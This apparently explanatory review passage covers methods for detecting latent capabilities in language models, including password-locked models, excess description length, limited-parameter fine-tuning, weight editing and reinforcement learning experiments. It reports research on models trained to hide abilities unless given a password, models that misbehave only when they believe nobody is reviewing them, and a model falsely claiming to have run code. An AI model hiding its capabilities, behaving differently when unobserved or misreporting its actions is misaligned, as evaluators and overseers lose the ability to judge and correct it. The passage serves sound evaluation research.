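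In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues brought the question closer to safety testing with models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. For the programming task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate the much smaller Pythia-1B when the password was missing, then fine-tuned it on answers by GPT-4. Training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four. Demonstrations from one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on other groups, and fine-tuning could bring back skills locked with a different password. Demonstrating one skill doesn't show how to perform another, so the examples must have taught the model something more general, such as that good answers were wanted.

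Multiple-choice questions were the exception. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, recovering most of the hidden performance took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A letter chosen from four carries at most 2 bits on average, so a few hundred letters could add up to a few hundred bits, even for a skill the model certainly had. No fixed number of examples or bits therefore separates latent skills from absent ones across all tasks.

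The researchers in both studies had the advantage of knowing which skills the models had, because they had put them there. But in most of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning had created the lock, which makes it the kind of wrapper that Jain and colleagues found easy to remove. A skill that ordinary pretraining has left half-formed might be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some models from the beginning of training and got broadly similar results, which is some evidence against this worry.

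### What the bit counts add

Neither study offered a way to tell, for an ordinary model, whether a success after fine-tuning came from an existing skill or a newly taught one. *Excess Description Length* sets out the theory for such a method, and its companion, *Bits That Count*, reports tests of it on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on TinyStories. The two patterns of excess description length (EDL) appeared across models and tasks.

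Two controls strengthen these results. When the researchers shuffled the answers in the training data so that they no longer matched the questions, EDL fell to nearly zero, so it does not rise merely because a model has had a lot of training. They also changed what a model could do beforehand. When they first taught it the skill in another form, such as multiplication through operator notation, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This second control is the best evidence in the two papers, because only the model's earlier training had changed, and the researchers knew how.

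The intervention shows that having a skill makes the bit count small. An evaluator needs to infer the reverse, from a small count that the model already had the skill, and this inference is valid only if nothing else can make the count small.

The number of trainable parameters can serve as a measure too. *Bits That Count* also studied LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. Such an adapter falls clearly behind full fine-tuning if it has to store too many bits per trainable parameter. Donoway and colleagues put the limit at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. An adapter with 10,000 parameters would therefore start to fall behind at between 100 and 1,000 bits if the skill was latent, but only above 10,000 bits if it was absent. They consider the reason for these limits an open question.

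*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The share recovered follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of parameters grows. A hundred parameters stored as 32-bit numbers can hold at most 3,200 bits, and Donoway and colleagues note that trained parameters rarely come near that limit. The random choice is important because it means the selection contains no information about the task. Still, "up to half" is the best case, and some of the gap may come from things that are easy for any model to learn, such as the expected form of the answer.

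A comparison model can help rule that out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody was reviewing its answers. One version, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Five control versions always behaved well. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompting attack. They then fine-tuned all ten versions on 450 examples that openly showed the bad behaviour, but allowed only a random share of the parameters to change. When 5% of the parameters could change, each version with a hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than its control. When too few could change, neither learned anything, and when all could change, the controls caught up.

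The method can also compare behaviours within one model. A large prompt search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour. When they trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, the false claims reached 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. In all these cases the models could produce the behaviour and differed in how readily they did so, which makes the task easier than detecting a skill. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses something, and it needs examples of whatever the tester is looking for.

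### A small edit can install a new skill

These methods treat a small change as a sign that the skill was already there. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. In that study, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, wrote programs that directly alter the weights of a small network, without the gradual adjustments of ordinary training. One test used a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which had 205,008 weights and had learned eight operations on strings of symbols. The new operation was to replace symbols according to a table. The language model received the table and 64 examples of the old operations, but none of the new one.

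Its program changed 4,465 weights, or 2.18% of the total. Before the edit, the network solved none of the new problems. Afterwards, it solved all of those with strings of 4 to 8 symbols and 92.75% of those with strings of 9 to 12, and its score on the old operations stayed at 100%. The program made the network mark inputs that called for the new operation, used one attention head to carry the mark to the output, and wrote a lookup table from outside the network into 16 little-used units. Li and colleagues present this as a case in which they had found nothing in the original network that directly supported the new skill.

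The number of changed weights cannot distinguish this case from one in which an edit uses existing abilities. Li and colleagues also tested edits on SCAN, where a network translates commands into sequences of actions. Their Transformer had seen the verb "jump" only on its own, and it failed every command that combined "jump" with other words. A program that changed 257 weights raised its score on those commands from 0% to 99.8%. The program gave "jump" an internal representation midway between those of "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. The network then combined "jump" with other words as it already did with the other verbs. But another SCAN program, which taught the combination "around right" by using the network's own representation of left and right, changed 25,056 weights. The program that installed a lookup table from nothing changed less than a fifth as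 many.

Combining the new skill with old ones was a more informative test. When a problem required the symbol table together with one of the old operations, the edited network got only 5.95% right, whereas "jump" worked inside the old commands at once. But this isn't a general test for latent skills, because ordinary fine-tuning on examples generated from the same table also taught the network something new, and that version got 100% of the combined problems right. A skill that fails in combinations was probably added without being integrated with the others, but one that works in them may have been there already or been taught well. The symbol table result also comes from a single session on one small network.

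A small edit can be misleading for two reasons. The first is that some new skills have short descriptions. A table that rearranges 16 symbols is one of about 2 × 10¹³ possibilities, so about 44 bits are enough to specify it. If a 44-bit edit got a model to multiply, that would be strong evidence that it could already do so, but an edit of that size could teach it the table from scratch. An evaluator therefore has to compare the size of the edit with the length of the skill's shortest description, which nobody knows for most useful skills.

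The other is that information can enter the network without passing through the examples. In the experiment with randomly chosen parameters, the training examples were the only source of information about the task. In WeightCode, a far larger model chose which weights to change and what values to give them, and EDL would not measure that contribution. If a training procedure already contained the symbol table and wrote it into the network on seeing the first example, the losses would be 2.0 bits on that example and 0.2 on every later one. The EDL would be 1.8 bits, slightly less than Model A's. The questions can also supply information that EDL misses, because Bob has them from the start and Alice's count excludes them. A training set whose questions included a worked method would teach that method while adding few bits to her count.

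### How the training procedure changes the verdict

EDL depends on the training procedure, so Donoway and colleagues advise keeping that procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. A high learning rate, which makes the model change more after each example, may lead to a lower final loss but larger losses along the way. Their proof that EDL is never negative on average assumes that no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples. Training for too long can break this assumption, because the model starts to memorise its examples. A single run gives only an estimate, which varies with the examples chosen and their order, so they recommend reporting a margin of error.

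The choice of procedure can change the result by much more than a margin of error. Li and colleagues also used a network that steered a simulated agent to a named object but never picked anything up. Using eight demonstrations of picking up an object, a program written by the language model raised the success rate from 0% to 98.4%. Gradient training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1%, under a rule that allowed almost no loss of the old skill. A tester who relied on gradient training would have found little or no sign of the skill. With the other method, the tester would have reported that eight examples were enough, although part of that success came from the language model's knowledge of how to write such programs.

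Learning the answer format can also make an absent skill look latent. Suppose the training answers all read "The answer is 7", with a different number each time. A model that has not seen this pattern may need about 12 bits for the first few words, and almost none after a handful of examples. Even if it cannot do the arithmetic, its EDL per example drops quickly at first, as it does for a latent skill, and may rise again when the arithmetic starts to improve. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Learning the format can also reveal a real skill, if the model was already doing the sums correctly but the grader rejected how it wrote them. A tester can distinguish these cases by checking whether the numbers themselves are right.

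An average over many questions may also hide a skill that helps on only a few of them. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of the test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. Donoway and colleagues point out that EDL can therefore be low even when the model improves a lot on a small group of inputs. For a dangerous skill, that group may be the one that matters, so a tester should measure it separately.

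### Weak demonstrators

A skill may also fail to appear because the examples are poor. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but did not reach the level they showed with the password, and more demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap. Good demonstrations can also fall short. In a task that asked for explanations of errors in code, training on the reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them closely. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from its own strong version, it always came very close to its full performance. Nobody has such answers in a real test, because they come from the hidden skill that the tester is trying to find.

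EDL does not correct for this, because it measures how well the model learns to predict the demonstrator. If a demonstrator gets 40% of the answers right and the model learns to imitate it exactly, the model will also score 40%. Its loss may fall after very few examples, which looks like elicitation, while its better answers stay hidden. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a hidden skill may exceed that of anyone who could demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can often still recover the skill as long as someone can recognise a good answer.

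### What a tester can find out beforehand

Before fine-tuning, Model A and Model B both have a loss of 2.0 bits. The difference appears only when somebody fine-tunes them, so a tester has to try fine-tuning before outsiders do. For a skill like Model A's, this takes little training, and a failed attempt with good examples is evidence that a similar attempt by someone else would also fail. It is weaker evidence about attempts with better examples or a better training procedure. The date of the jump still depends on when somebody supplies the examples.

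For a skill like Model B's, a tester who stops at 100 examples sees the loss fall only from 2.0 to about 1.8 bits. A rising EDL per example would be a warning that the model is still learning and that more data may improve it much further. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether the early part of the curve can predict a model's final performance. Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones does not answer this question, because it predicts the effect of further pretraining, not the effect of more fine-tuning examples on the model under test.

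## Reinforcement learning from few or no successes

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations, but the model has to produce good answers itself. If it never does, RL has no successes to reinforce. Researchers disagree about whether RL can do more than make rare successes frequent.

### What the checker's verdicts do

The experiments below mostly use RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each training problem, the software samples several answers, typically 8 or 16. An automatic checker compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against test cases, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used method called GRPO then decides how strongly to reinforce answer i by comparing its reward with the rewards of the whole group:

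Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes an answer more probable if its A is positive and less probable if its A is negative. If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so A is +2.65 for the right answer and −0.38 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

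If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, it takes about 125,000 groups on average to get one success. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model generates no correct answers.

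### The case that RL only sharpens

On one view, RL only sharpens a model, concentrating probability on answers the model could already give. If so, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion against versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models received no worked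 examples in their prompts, which if anything put them at a disadvantage.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it during training on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
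| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With more training, the model did better on single attempts but could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts. But on MATH500, the model was ahead of the base model at k = 256 after 150 steps, as were models trained with five other algorithms, although a one-point lead on 500 problems is only five problems.

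When k is large, a checker that reads only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave sound reasoning in at least one answer for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model gave sound reasoning for five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. These samples are small, but guessing does not seem to explain the base models' lead. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck.

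The trained model also seemed to solve few problems that the base model had not. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' lines of reasoning already exist in the base model. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is low when the base model gives each successive token a high probability. These perplexities were as low as those of the base model's most predictable answers. This evidence is weak because it comes from 16 answers to each of two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can be low even when the base model is very unlikely to take a decisive step. If the base model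 gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would take that step about once in a million attempts.

Pass@k can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve. A model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained one copy of a base model by imitation and another by RL on the same problems. On Minerva, the RL version solved more problems with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the imitation version solved more with 256 attempts per problem (66.9% against 55.2%).

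### Gains that a better test would have predicted

If RL mostly sharpens, the problems it fixes should be ones the base model sometimes solved. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, checked this for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong in its greedy answer before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times on each. If these are a fair sample, the share of fixed problems that the base model could not solve in 64 attempts is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. But a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so RL had plenty of successes to learn from, and the result can't be extended to problems with a success rate of one in 10,000.

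Part of the gain had little to do with mathematics. Du and colleagues scored a general-purpose model of the same size in two ways. The strict score counted a correct answer only if it was in the answer tags that the training rewarded, while the lenient score counted any response with the right number. A short period of RL raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Steering the base model towards the internal features that RL had strengthened had a similar effect. Those features respond mostly to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols.

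The first run had levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking to almost nothing, so Du and colleagues restarted from that point at a constant rate. After 2,000 more steps, the lenient score had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 more correct answers. This suggests a real improvement, but a difference this size could occur by chance on a test that small.

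In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman controlled which methods a small model knew before RL. They taught it one or both of two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles written in made-up symbols. One method works forwards from the starting number and suits puzzles that ask for a result, while the other works backwards and suits puzzles that ask for an unknown start. Models that learned one method and models that learned both all scored about 80% on short puzzles. After RL on longer puzzles, the forward-only models reached about 60% and the backward-only models about 50%, while the models with both methods passed 95%. RL had taught the models with both methods which one to use for each type of puzzle, and the researchers saw no new method appear. Sorting the answers by method and puzzle type before RL would have revealed the difference between the models, even though their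 overall scores were about the same.

Evidence from model internals is mixed on whether reinforcement learning builds new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that this training changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that have no detectable role in reasoning at the first few checkpoints and a clear one by the end, and treats them as abilities built from scratch. However, a feature that is active only in rare correct answers could also have an average near zero, so this result does not rule out sharpening.

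### Can training leave the base model's support?

A theoretical argument seems to settle the dispute without any experiment. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Many RL recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The distribution that best balances the reward against this penalty is

π*(y) ∝ q(y) · e^(βR(y)),

where q(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward of 1 or 0, and β grows as the penalty weakens. Rewards only multiply probabilities that the base model supplies, and zero times anything is zero. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, define capacity accordingly. A model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability other than zero. They conclude that training on human preferences, of which they treat RLVR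 as a variant, does not create reasoning abilities that the base model lacks.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the case it rules out hardly ever arises. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so even a network with random parameters would have this capacity for every question, and no training could add to it. The formula is more informative when success is rare. Summing it over all correct answers shows that training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^β. With β = 14, this factor is about 1.2 million, which would raise a success rate of 10⁻⁴ to 99% but leave a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ practically at zero.

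The formula describes the best possible distribution, and training can move towards it only if sampling produces some successes. The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas real training changes parameters that all problems share, so a model that improves on one problem may begin to solve another on which it has never earned a reward. Wu and colleagues changed their paper's subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin", and they count a question as within reach only if the model solves it within a stated number of samples.

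Sampling with a cut-off can rule out correct answers that a base model would otherwise occasionally produce. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 95%. If every correct answer needs some token below the cut-off, the base model will fail however many answers are sampled. Training that lifts the token above the cut-off would then produce a success where there had been none, even if the underlying probability had changed only slightly.

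### Problems that the base model never solved

A prominent 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues claims that RL can expand what a model is able to solve. Their method, ProRL, trains for much longer than usual, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, and the software periodically replaces that copy with the current model so that the model can keep changing. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a later report on the same approach, gives improvements over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Gains in ordinary scores like these don't show whether the model gained a new ability or became more reliable at using one it already had.

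Wu and colleagues ran that test on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Two sets of samples from the same model would also differ on some questions, because a question with a very low success rate may be solved in one set and not in the other by chance. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the excess of losses, though it may explain some of the 48 gains. Of those gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of samples tried.

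The AIME comparison is less informative than it looks. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. A program guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would solve nearly all of them with that many attempts, so the trained model's lower score may be partly due to its wrong answers being less varied.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain the losses differently in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If one of eight training answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it continues to narrow the range of answers the model gives. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its data, the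 last 15 raised the average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve some new problems.

To look for such successes, Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, though a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some of the newly solvable problems would have been solved without any training, because a problem with a success rate of 0.3% fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time and has a 54% chance of at least one success in another 256 attempts.

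Their other experiment is more convincing. When the model learned only from problems on which all eight training answers had failed, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Learning only from problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. The gain seems to contradict the rule that a model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, but it probably occurs because Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1. If the training rule uses that score directly, without subtracting the group's average, it makes all eight wrong answers less probable and so shifts probability to other answers, without indicating which of them are right. This can help when a correct answer is nearby, but it gives little guidance when almost every alternative is also wrong.

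### A new puzzle, from 0% to nearly 100%

The clearest case of RL producing success from apparent failure is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). To get problems that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, the paper adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. It uses newly generated puzzles and a new, small programming language for the factories. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 0% at pass@128.

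If those attempts covered the 100 test puzzles, they amount to 12,800 failures, which limit the average success rate to about 0.02%. One training step used 768 answers (16 for each of 48 puzzles), so at that rate a success would have appeared about every five or six steps. Plain RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, which suggests the real rate was even lower.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed, so that training could favour the better programs even when none passed every test. This worked for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. It presumably stalled because a program can pass many test cases without containing the key idea.

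Sun and colleagues gave the model partial credit as a warm-up, then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved nearly 100% of the puzzles. The researchers call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long stretch without visible progress.

The shape of this curve is partly explained by how much information the checker's verdicts carry. If every program fails, 768 verdicts carry no information. They carry at most about 1 bit per step at a success rate of 0.01%, about 62 bits at 1%, and the full 768 at 50%. Each success makes further successes more likely, and these provide more information, so progress speeds up. A rate that stays under 1% may already be climbing. A rise from 0.01% to 0.5% is fifty-fold, but it is invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.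 If training follows this pattern, counting successes over several steps and plotting them on a logarithmic scale would give some warning.

The success was sensitive to the recipe, as the outcomes for HAS and for PREPEND, a harder family, show.

| Puzzle family | Training | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|
| HAS | Pass-or-fail reward only | No progress |
| HAS | Partial credit only | Under 0.01% |
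| HAS | Partial credit, then pass-or-fail | Under 1% for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% |
| HAS | Easy families, then pattern matching, then HAS | Nearly all |
| HAS | Easy families, then number comparison, then HAS | Low, then no further progress |
| PREPEND | Partial credit | Zero throughout |

The two preparatory families in the middle of the table are about equally difficult. Pattern matching resembles HAS, since both require the program to detect a sequence of colours, whereas number comparison requires it to read the colours as binary digits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also orders the training problems, and measures each one's difficulty by drawing many samples from the model about to train on it.

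Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, on another kind of Manufactoria puzzle, and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. The base model could already solve some easy bouncing-ball cases, so that jump is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can work without any initial successes. In one run, performance collapsed when training continued after the jump.

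The HAS result does not contradict the support argument, because the base model gave every correct program a tiny probability. But it shows that the argument rules out little in practice. The ability was absent relative to a budget of 128 samples per puzzle, and also relative to a plain RL run, which used far more compute. Adding partial credit and several hundred training steps was enough to bring it out. Whether the finished programs contain a new idea or recombine familiar ones is a separate question. Wang and colleagues argue that RL can build new composite abilities out of steps that a model can already do.

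### What tests on the base model could have shown

For problems that the base model sometimes solves, tests before RL can show much of what RL will achieve. Du and colleagues found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached after RL without examples. On MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the way to the 61.4% after RL. Karan and Du showed that better sampling can also come close to RL on a single final answer.

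Pass@k is less useful for predicting how reliable the trained model will become. On the Omni-MATH test problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points higher than the pass@1 of models trained with any of the six algorithms. Even if the base model can solve a problem once in 256 attempts, ordinary training may not make it solve the problem every time.

When the base model never succeeds, its pass rate is almost no help in predicting what RL will do. A tester would have recorded zero for both HAS and PREPEND, and could not have known that one would reach nearly 100% while the other stayed at zero under a similar warm-up.

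With partial credit, a tester can learn a little more by drawing 16 answers to each problem and checking whether their partial scores differ. If the scores are all equal, this reward gives GRPO no more signal than pass-or-fail does. If they differ, training can at least begin, but it may not succeed. Partial scores on PREPEND rose modestly before they stalled, though a stall on HAS did not mean failure.

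Only a trial training run could have revealed the HAS jump itself. Each of Sun and colleagues' runs took 16 high-end processors about three days for 1,000 steps, which is feasible for a developer but requires far more computation than a prompt test. A tester who stopped 400 steps after switching rewards would have reported a failure. A flat curve at the end of a longer run would also have been inconclusive, since the plateau that Du and colleagues saw came from the learning-rate schedule. Even a trial that fails after thousands of steps rules out only its own combination of rewards and preparatory problems. The two families of preparatory problems for HAS were about equally difficult but led to opposite results, so a tester who tried only number comparison would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

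## Combining skills and completing long chains of steps

A model that can do every step of a task separately may still fail the whole task. It may be unable to combine the steps, for example because it doesn't recognise which one comes next or cannot use the result of one in another. Or it may combine them correctly and still make a mistake somewhere, which becomes more likely as the chain gets longer. If such mistakes are the only problem, testers can calculate the chance of finishing the whole task from the scores on its steps, so they can predict a sudden jump in success. If the model cannot combine the steps, testers may be unable to predict from high step scores when it will learn to.

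### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination of skills soon becomes impossible, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with an artificial task in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. Each problem gave a network a string of six symbols and a list of five functions to apply in order. Some functions replaced each symbol according to a fixed table, and others rearranged the six positions. In one design, each place in the list had its own four functions. That makes 20 functions to learn, but 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to choose one for each place. Allowing places to stay empty raises the number to 5⁵ = 3,125, and also allowing any function in any place raises it to about 4 million.

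The researchers used 1,000 inputs to check each combination they tested. At that rate, testing the 20 functions separately requires 20,000 answers, testing the 1,024 combinations requires about a million, and testing the 4 million combinations requires about 4 billion.

Networks trained on only a few of the combinations could carry out a very large number of others. They did better when they wrote down the result after each function than when they had to give the final string at once. If each function had always appeared in the same place in training, the networks failed on some lists that put it elsewhere. They needed a modest amount of variety in the training order to overcome this.

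Ramesh and colleagues point out that a benchmark of separate skills underestimates a model that has learned to combine them, but is enough for one that has not. A tester who does not know the training data cannot tell which case applies without trying some combinations. Problems with only one function also hardly test how a model selects the function to apply. In these networks, the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, made that selection, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, carried out the function.

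### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine skills?

Those networks learned to combine functions during pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that RL can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. They invented string-transforming functions to avoid problems the model might have seen in pretraining. They taught the model each function separately by ordinary next-token training, then applied RL to problems that required two functions in succession, g(f(x)). The model learned to handle pairs it had never seen, as well as chains of more than two functions, which had not appeared during RL. The ability also carried over to a different task, for which the model had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training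 on the same data produced none of these results.

In Ni, Tan and colleagues' *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), RL failed at seemingly the same task. Networks with about 45 million parameters learned from scratch to apply two operations to strings of five characters. One operation replaces each character according to a fixed table, and the other moves the first character to the end. The networks were pretrained on 67 million problems, each of which required the same operation twice. They then failed every mixed problem, which required one operation followed by the other. RL did not help, even when it trained them on mixed problems. But when mixed problems made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the networks solved 75% of them before any RL, and RL added up to 10 percentage points.

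In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs of mathematical skills. For each pair, they trained the model on 1,000 problems that needed one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that needed both. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and the combined problem asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. RL often raised scores on the separate skills a great deal, in one case by nearly 70 points from 13%. Scores on the combined problems mostly rose by about 6 points or not at all, and the score on the polynomial problem did not rise. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points on their combined problems, but most of those gains disappeared when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

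Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose arithmetic puzzles appeared in the discussion of RL, found that RL improved a model's ability to combine skills only if its earlier supervised examples had included some combinations. They treat combining skills as a case of getting better at an existing method, and in their experiments that kind of improvement required RL problems harder than the supervised examples.

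These designs differ in ways that remove part of the conflict.

| Study | Starting model | Problems used in RL | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Language model, taught the separate functions | Pairs of functions | Learned, including longer chains |
| Yuan and colleagues, control | The same | Separate functions only | Failed |
| Ni and colleagues | Small network, no mixed problems in pretraining | Mixed or unmixed | 0% before and after |
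| Ni and colleagues | Small network, 2.5% mixed problems in pretraining | Mixed or unmixed | 75% before, up to 10 points more after |
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Separate skills only | Little or no gain for most pairs |

In both *OMEGA* and the control experiment of Yuan and colleagues, RL on separate skills improved those skills but did little for their combination. *OMEGA* also sets a harder kind of problem. The string problems of Yuan and colleagues tell the model which functions to apply and in what order, whereas the polynomial problem in *OMEGA* requires it to work out how the two skills fit together. And in some *OMEGA* pairs, the model had not really learned both skills. Its accuracy at counting triangles in a rotated polygon rose by nearly 70 points, to 83%, but its accuracy at the paired skill, pattern matching, rose only from 6% to 22%. If a combined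 problem needs both skills and the chances multiply, the model would solve about 0.83 × 0.22, or 18%, even if it had no trouble combining them.

The real disagreement is between Yuan and colleagues and Ni and colleagues, who both used composed problems in RL. Ni and colleagues' small networks started with no successes on mixed problems, so RL had nothing to reinforce. This was likely because the second operation in their pretraining data always matched the first, so a network could get every answer right without using the second instruction. A 2.5% share of mixed examples is still about 1.7 million examples. Yuan and colleagues started from a language model, which had presumably been trained on ordinary text containing many instructions with several parts. Since RL worked, this model must have solved some of the composed problems early on. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues also started from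 a pretrained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so ordinary pretraining is evidently not always enough.

In tests run before RL, high scores on separate skills are poor evidence that RL will teach a model to combine them. A few successes on the simplest combinations, even at a rate of one in several hundred attempts, are better evidence. Finding no successes is ambiguous, as it was for the Manufactoria puzzles.

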